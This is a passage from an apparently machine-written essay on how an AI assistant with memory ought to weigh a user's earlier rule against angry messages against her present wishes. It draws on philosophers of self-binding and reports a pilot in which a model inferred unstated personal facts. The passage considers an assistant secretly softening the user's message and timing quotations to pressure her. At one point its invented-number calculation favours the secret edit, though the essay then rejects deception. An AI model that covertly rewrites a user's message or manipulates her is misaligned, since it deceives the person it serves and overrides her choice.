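A simulated user has no embarrassment or real secrets, so these percentages may not apply to people. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight real participants, who had 30 conversations each and were told not to state eight facts, including their age and income. The assistant's memory switched on and off every five conversations. For all eight people, the model worked out more facts for the first time while memory was on than while it was off. By the end, it had three to six facts right for each person, and seven people didn't recall stating at least one of the facts it got right.

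A pilot with eight people can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. Some participants may also have forgotten facts they had stated. Still, the pilot shows how a company can learn more about people without their noticing, so a survey of how watched they feel would be a poor measure of their privacy.

Either design could prompt the user to reveal more. If the softened draft mentions the money her sister owes, she may correct the amount. If the assistant quotes everything she said on Sunday, she may start explaining what her sister did this time. Ignoring the reminder should not count as information about her, since she might be busy.

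The researchers found a fairly simple remedy, at least for simulated users. They told the assistant not to state, assume or ask about the user's personal facts unless she brought them up. In the two models they tested, this reduced the personal information revealed in the summaries to about the same level as without memory, and the replies were just as helpful. A reminder can't follow that instruction exactly, because it has to repeat something she said earlier. But on Thursday she has already mentioned her sister, so the assistant can quote "Don't let me send anything the same night" and offer two buttons, one to wait and one to write the message now. She can answer without telling it anything about the quarrel.

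## How much authority an earlier statement should have

If an assistant offers one button to wait and another to write the message now, the user can set aside her Sunday rule with a tap. In practice, this gives what she wants on Thursday priority over the rule. The assistant needs a reason for that, because she made the rule for the evenings when she would want to break it.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students a similar question about the *Odyssey*: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The captain who begs them to untie him had earlier told them not to.

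The answer may depend on why the user was calm on Sunday. In one case, the *ordinary quarrel*, her sister was rude on the phone and the user will hardly care by Saturday. In the other, the *unpaid debt*, her anger is justified, because her sister has owed her money for three years and the user learns on Thursday that her sister has told their mother it was all paid back. The user was calm on Sunday only because she had decided, once again, not to think about the money. Her rule was partly a way to avoid an argument she needs to have.

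### Binding oneself in advance

*Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) discusses the traditional view of self-binding, in which people make a decision while calm to prevent others they might make later in the heat of emotion. They can remove an option, make it more expensive or slower to take, or keep themselves from finding out about it. In ancient Rome, some people who got rash when drunk told their servants to take them away from the party. Sunday's rule works the same way in the ordinary quarrel.

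But Elster also points out in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people sometimes bind themselves *to* anger to get their way. The user might say on Sunday, "If Anna asks for more money, don't let me be nice about it." That is a calm instruction to be harsh, and an assistant that treated every earlier statement as a request for restraint would take it to mean the opposite.

Elster also quotes his friend Jens Arup Seip, a historian, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier view. Ulysses had himself tied up, but he also put wax in the rowers' ears. Who gains from Sunday's rule also matters. In the unpaid debt case, the rule binds the user, but her sister gets another week without having to explain herself.

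In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling defined the problem more exactly by contrasting two hotel guests who each expect to want to watch the late film. One plans to satisfy that wish by making sure the room has a television, while the other plans to defeat it by asking for a room without one.

Most planning is of the first sort. We let our later wishes decide, as when we book a winter holiday in July. In the second sort, Schelling thinks the person is like two people who take turns being in charge, with no inner referee to weigh both wishes fairly. Anyone who wants to help has to choose between them, and Schelling asks how "we decide which side we are on."

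He thinks the choice is easy in familiar cases. We discount what people say when they are angry or drunk, and we usually feel we owe more to the sober person who asked for our help, since that person will want an explanation tomorrow. This favours Sunday's rule in an ordinary quarrel.

But Schelling distrusts his own easy answers. He notes that he writes only when he is awake, so he never argues the case as the self who would rather stay in bed. Developers are presumably also fairly calm when they write their policies on angry messages.

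Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab, whose sailors hold him down while a blacksmith burns his wound closed to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop but later shows no resentment. Schelling first took this as proof that the sailors were right, then changed his mind, because someone who is no longer in pain can be thankful even if the pain wasn't worth it. The user's saying on Saturday that she's glad she sent nothing isn't conclusive either. In the unpaid debt case, she might be glad because she has avoided the argument again.

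Schelling also mentions a drunk man who tells his friends to ignore his sober self, who is too inhibited to say what he thinks of his wife or his employer. Schelling says the friends' obligation is usually to the sober man. But the drunk man's argument has some merit in the unpaid debt case, because the user dares to bring up the money only when she is angry.

According to Schelling, Elster once proposed that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead, not the one absorbed in the moment. That test would pick the Sunday self in both cases, because people plan ahead to avoid arguments as well as to be kind. But Schelling, discussing patients who ask to die at night and are relieved at midday that nobody listened, concludes that "both selves can be authentic." If so, the helper has to be fair to both, and can't settle the matter by working out which one is real.

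### Earlier wishes and present capacity

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made one of the best-known arguments for obeying earlier wishes. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argues that respect for a patient's autonomy requires doctors to follow instructions the patient wrote before developing dementia, even if the patient now wants something else. He calls this *precedent autonomy*.

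Dworkin argues that we let people make their own decisions so that they can shape their lives according to their own values, which he calls the *integrity view*. He rejects the *evidentiary view*, which is that we let people decide because they usually know their own interests best. His reason is that we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. On the integrity view, giving an instruction about one's own future dementia is part of shaping one's life, so the instruction still counts after the person can no longer shape their life.

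This might seem to support holding the user to Sunday's rule, but Dworkin's central example supports the opposite. A Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions, signs a document refusing them even if he later weakens and asks for one. Dworkin compares him to Ulysses at the mast. He then considers three versions of what happens:

| When he needs the blood | Will he be appalled afterwards? | What Dworkin would do |
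|---|---|---|
| He is competent and pleads for it | Not stated | Give it |
| He is competent and pleads for it | Yes, by tomorrow | Give it |
| The accident has deranged him and he demands it | Yes, once he recovers | Withhold it |

The last two rows differ only in whether the person is still in charge of his own life. A competent person who changes his mind has made a new decision, and Dworkin would respect it even when everyone expects him to regret it. Dworkin adds in a note that giving in to temptation can be an exercise of autonomy.

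The user on Thursday is furious but competent. By Dworkin's reasoning, her present request takes priority in both cases, even in the ordinary quarrel, where she will almost certainly regret it. Drink could matter more than anger. If she were too drunk to follow a conversation, she would be closer to the deranged man, and Sunday's rule would regain its authority. A few glasses of wine wouldn't be enough, because by competence Dworkin means the general capacity to run one's life by one's own values.

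He sets another limit that counts against the softened draft. Precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the circumstances the person is now in. A choice that merely fits her character or habits isn't enough, because then other people would be making her life for her. "Don't let me send anything the same night" is a decision about evenings like Thursday, but she never decided that the assistant should rewrite her messages, however well that might fit her usual kindness.

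Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, thinks Dworkin gives earlier wishes too much power even over people with dementia. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, a strikingly happy woman with Alzheimer's disease, had once signed an instruction refusing lifesaving treatment. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that if a patient can still enjoy and take part in life, carers should sometimes disregard instructions that would hasten death. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) still wanted limits on such directives, because of the shortcomings of deciding in advance and the duty to protect people living with disabilities.

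In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that patients with dementia have lost the capacity for autonomy. If some of them still have it, their current wishes may deserve respect as autonomous decisions.

Dresser wants to protect the present interests of a patient with dementia, which aren't always the same as the patient's present wishes. So even if those interests can outweigh an old instruction, the same may not be true of a competent adult's present wishes. Margo plainly benefits from staying alive, but it's much less clear that the user benefits from sending a cruel message in an ordinary quarrel.

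Dresser's doubts about deciding in advance apply more directly to the unpaid debt case. When the user made her rule on Sunday, she didn't know what her sister had told their mother. She made it for quarrels like the ones she'd had before, and this one is different. An assistant that quotes the rule should give her a chance to say so.

### Wanting to be moved by one's anger

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the Princeton philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues that merely having a desire doesn't give a person a reason to act on it. Instead, it gives him "a problem", because he must either accept the desire as his own or disown it. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly feels a desire to kill his son. The father is horrified and disowns the desire, so according to Frankfurt he doesn't have even a weak reason to act on it.

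Frankfurt uses this idea to explain free will, which he says people have when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by. Someone who wants to act generously but acts out of envy lacks free will at that moment. In his 1971 paper, quoted in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt makes the same point about an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it.

When the user said on Sunday that she writes things she regrets, she seemed to be disowning her anger. If she still feels that way on Thursday and sends the message anyway, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But by then she may endorse her anger without reservation, in which case Frankfurt would say she has all the freedom a person can reasonably hope for.

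He distinguishes this unity at one moment from *caring*, which lasts over time. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it, and takes steps to revive the desire if it fades. The rule she made on Sunday looks like one of those steps. She has to decide for herself whether she still cares about being kind to her sister, and a reminder gives her a chance to do that, whereas an assistant that softens her draft without telling her makes the decision for her.

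Frankfurt counts "hot surges of anarchic emotion" among the things that merely happen to us, like a muscle spasm, when nothing in the circumstances warrants them. The user has good reason to be angry about the debt. She can still disown her anger, but it would be odd for the assistant to treat it like a spasm.

An objection from the philosopher Gary Watson matters a great deal in that case. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, by Peeters, quotes him asking what gives a wish about one's desires any special connection to oneself. Watson objects that the wish may be just another desire, and that it seems arbitrary to stop there. Frankfurt later admitted that his early account of how people commit themselves to a desire was "terribly obscure."

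On Sunday the user wished not to act on her anger, but that wish may have come from a fear of arguments. If so, it isn't more truly hers than the anger just because it is a wish about the anger. She might read the reminder on Thursday and realise that she no longer respects her reason for making the rule.

### Whether a reminder leaves the choice free

These arguments mostly support letting her decide on Thursday, provided the decision is really hers. The reminder design is meant to ensure this, but the assistant still chooses which of her words to show and when.

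Suppose that, a week before she made the rule, she told the assistant, "I never tell Anna when she's hurt me, and then I resent it for months." If the assistant quotes only Sunday's rule, even accurately and with the right date, it misleads her about what she has said by making restraint look like her settled view. In the unpaid debt case, the earlier remark is more relevant than the rule.

The timing of a reminder can also put pressure on her. A reminder shown before she starts typing informs her. If the assistant waits until she has finished and then places the rule next to her cruellest line, it is using the contrast to make her back down. It could add more pressure by writing "You promised", or by telling her that she has kept the rule for eleven weeks and is about to break her streak.

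Tactics like these play on people's wish to seem consistent, as the hypocrisy experiments do.

If developers train the assistant on how often users drop an angry message after a reminder, it will get better at finding the quotations that make them drop it, even if nobody at the company intends this. The developer may also prefer restraint for its own sake, because a cruel message written by its product could end up in the news. Schelling worries about a similar mixture of motives when relatives help a patient decide whether to go on living, and asks how they can keep their help from becoming, or looking like, an attempt to persuade.

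A reminder is closer to information than pressure under these conditions:

1. The user made the statement for this purpose, and the assistant quotes it in full with its date.
2. The assistant also tells her about anything she has said that points the other way.
3. It chooses quotations by a rule that can favour either side. It would quote "Don't let me be nice about the money" if she were writing a meek reply.
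4. It shows the reminder once, at a point in the process that the developer fixed in advance.
5. Both answers take the same effort, and the assistant doesn't comment on the one she picks.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The user is unlikely to want to read her complete history with her sister at 11:40 pm, and some of it may be painful. The assistant could quote the rule and add, "You've also talked about wanting to be more direct with her. Do you want to see that?" The third condition is easier to check, because an outside auditor could count how often the assistant's reminders favour restraint or speaking up and compare this with what users said.

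A user who asked the assistant to stop her may also want more pressure than these conditions allow, since a polite notice with two equal buttons will hardly stop her. There's nothing wrong with pressure she requested, as long as she knew what she was asking for.

### Putting invented numbers on the two designs

A simple calculation shows what a developer has to believe for silent adjustment to come out ahead. All the costs in it are invented.

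Let *p* be the chance that Sunday's wish still holds on a particular night, meaning the user would regret sending the message. Sending a message she regrets does 10 units of harm, and so does losing one she would have stood by.

A reminder always causes an annoyance of 0.5. If the wish still holds, half of the reminders fail and she sends a message she regrets, which adds 5*p* on average. If the wish no longer holds, she taps "Write it now" and loses nothing else. The average total loss is 0.5 + 5*p*.

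In this calculation a silent adjustment always works, so it does no harm if the wish still holds. If the wish no longer holds, she loses a message that she had good reason to send. The expected harm is 10(1 − *p*).

Silence has the lower expected loss when 10(1 − *p*) < 0.5 + 5*p*. This simplifies to 15*p* > 9.5, so *p* must be above 0.63.

She may also find out. If there is a 30% chance of that, and the loss of trust counts as 8, the expected loss from discovery is 2.4. Silence then has the lower expected loss only if 15*p* is more than 11.9, which means *p* must be above 0.79.

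| Chance that the wish still holds | Write it at once | Reminder | Silent adjustment | Silent adjustment, with discovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Reminding the user is better than writing the message at once whenever *p* is above 0.1, so very little doubt is enough to justify a reminder. Reminders compare less favorably with secretly softening the message. If a user has made an explicit rule about her own temper and is now in an ordinary quarrel, *p* could easily be 0.9. On these numbers, secretly softening her message is the better choice, even allowing for the chance that she finds out.

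But the assistant doesn't know *p*. A user with an unpaid debt might have a *p* of 0.3, and at 11:40 pm she would sound just as furious as the user in the ordinary quarrel. If the assistant met equal numbers of both, the average *p* would be 0.6, and the reminder would have a slightly lower expected loss (3.5 against 4.0, before adding any loss from discovery). The reminder also lets each user act on what she knows about her own quarrel.

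The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **Silent adjustment always works.** In practice she may notice and ask again, or type the message herself. If that happened a fifth of the time, silence would need a *p* above 0.68, or above 0.90 with the discovery cost. The calculation also counts a softened message as fully respecting her wish, although on Sunday she asked to send nothing at all.
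- **A reminder never talks her out of a message she would have stood by.** If half of those users gave in too, the reminder would cost 5.5 whatever *p* was. Silence would then win above 0.45, or above 0.69 with the discovery cost.
- **Half of all reminders fail.** The gambling studies would support almost any figure. If 90% failed, silence would win above 0.5 before the discovery cost.
- **The two mistakes are equally bad.** Schelling would doubt that anyone can know this. He compares weighing one self's wishes against the other's to comparing the happiness of two different people, which many economists think is impossible in principle. He admits that we make such decisions anyway, because we have to.

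A more basic objection is that autonomy shouldn't be traded against annoyance. The calculation values the user's choice only because it tends to prevent regret, which is close to the evidentiary view that Dworkin rejects. On the integrity view, she is entitled to make her own decision even when it will probably be a bad one, however high *p* is.

If deceiving a competent adult about her own message is wrong, it doesn't become acceptable when the assistant is confident that she'll be sorry. A developer who just adds a penalty for deceiving her to the calculation therefore misses what is wrong with hidden influence. The penalty wouldn't have to be very large, because silence is the worse option at every value of *p* once its fixed penalties reach 5.5.

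It makes more sense to rule out deception first, at least when nobody is in danger, and then use the numbers to choose among the honest options, some of which are stronger than a reminder.

### A standing agreement for the sister

Suppose the assistant had asked her on Sunday what she wanted it to do. Below her own sentence, the resulting agreement might have five terms:

| Term | What they agree |
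|---|---|
| Trigger | She asks for a message to her sister between 9 pm and 7 am. |
| Permitted adjustment | The assistant takes down everything she wants to say but gives her no finished message until 7 am. It may offer one line for tonight: "I can't talk about this now. I'll call you tomorrow." |
| Expiry date | January 10, after the holidays. The assistant then asks once whether she wants to renew. |
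| Notice afterwards | At 7 am it gives her the message as she asked for it, tells her why it waited, and asks whether it was right to. |
| Override | She can cancel the wait at any time, and the assistant writes the message an hour later. If someone's safety is at stake, it helps at once. |

The assistant only has to check the time and a name to know when the adjustment applies. She chose the adjustment for circumstances she described, which meets Dworkin's requirement of an actual past decision. It also isn't secret, because on Thursday the assistant would tell her that it is holding the message and when she can have it.

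The wait is the part most likely to help with anger. Elster notes in *Explaining social behavior* that emotions tend to fade quickly, so almost any obstacle to acting immediately could work. Yet people rarely impose such delays on themselves, perhaps because they lack the technology. An assistant that drafts messages could provide it for some people.

Lawmakers already use delay like this. Schelling mentions parliaments that read a bill twice and offices that issue marriage licences only during the day. The delay stops people from acting on an impulse that lasts only an evening, and it does little harm to those who still want the same thing in the morning.

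The agreement can go into the same calculation, with two more invented numbers. Suppose the wait adds 1.5 in annoyance, and a fifth of the users whose wish still holds get around it by overriding it or typing the message themselves. The total is then 1.5 + 2*p*. This is lower than the reminder's total whenever *p* is above about 0.33, and lower than the total for silent adjustment, including the harm from discovery, until *p* reaches about 0.91. When *p* is 0.7, the total is 2.9 for the agreement and 4.0 for the reminder. But opening another app is very easy, and if half of those users got around the wait, the agreement would always do worse than a reminder.

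### When the trigger misfires

A trigger based on the clock will make obvious mistakes. The assistant will hold a midnight birthday message to her sister until 7 am, but will write whatever she likes when she is furious at noon on Saturday. It may also miss a cruel message she sends to the family group chat instead of to her sister.

She can correct these mistakes because she knows the terms and gets a notice each time. After the birthday, she might add an exception for friendly messages. The assistant would then have to judge a message's content, which is still easier than judging her mood. The mistake with the noon message is harder to fix, since a trigger that ran all day would interfere with ordinary messages about who is bringing dessert.

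An emergency exception creates a loophole, because she can just say it's an emergency. Schelling thinks that any arrangement to confine people at their own request would need someone to check what they are screaming about. An assistant can't check much from a phone. It should probably take her word, because being fooled would lead to one unkind text, while wrongly refusing could leave somebody in danger.

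### When she revokes it while angry

On Thursday she might write, "Delete that rule. I mean it." If the assistant obeys at once, the agreement is no stronger than a reminder. If it refuses until January 10, it overrules a competent adult for months because of something she said one Sunday.

The law avoids this problem by refusing to enforce promises that people make to themselves. Schelling explains that a promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to herself can therefore release herself whenever she likes. OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap, because it's unclear whether Sunday's instruction or Thursday's should count when they conflict.

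As a compromise, if she says "delete that rule" between 9 pm and 7 am, the assistant could wait an hour before doing so. If she still wants the message then, it should write it without arguing. During the day she could end the agreement immediately. This again depends on the time, so the assistant never has to decide whether she is calm enough to be believed.

Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness couldn't accept a delay, because he would die while he waited. The user can, which makes the delay easier to justify.

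### Agreements made for the wrong reasons

Schelling warns that the "wrong self" might be the first to set a rule. The user could be furious on Thursday night and set a rule that the assistant must never again help her write anything kind to her sister. The assistant could guard against this by asking her to confirm every new rule the next day before it takes effect. She would then have had to confirm Sunday's rule on Monday.

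Other people might also push her into an agreement. Schelling is most convinced by the objection that once people can prove they have bound themselves, employers, courts and spouses may start to demand it. A partner might say, "If you were serious about your temper, you'd switch that on." An expiry date limits the damage, and so would keeping the agreement private, because nobody can insist on proof that the app doesn't provide.

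None of this helps much with the unpaid debt. The agreement postpones the message until 7 am on Friday, when the user may again prefer not to think about the money. If so, she deletes the draft and thanks the assistant, but her sister still hasn't explained herself. Because the wait always ends in the morning, it favours what she wants when she is calm, including avoiding the argument.

Schelling notes that the two selves can hardly bargain, since they are never present at the same time. In a footnote he imagines each of them hiring a lawyer. An assistant with a memory could more simply carry messages between them. On Thursday it quotes the rule she wrote on Sunday, and on Friday morning it quotes what she wrote on Thursday night: "I'm done pretending this doesn't matter."

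She could make that a second agreement. If she tells the assistant on Thursday night, "Don't let me drop this tomorrow", and confirms it on Friday, she is as entitled to be held to it as to the rule she made on Sunday.
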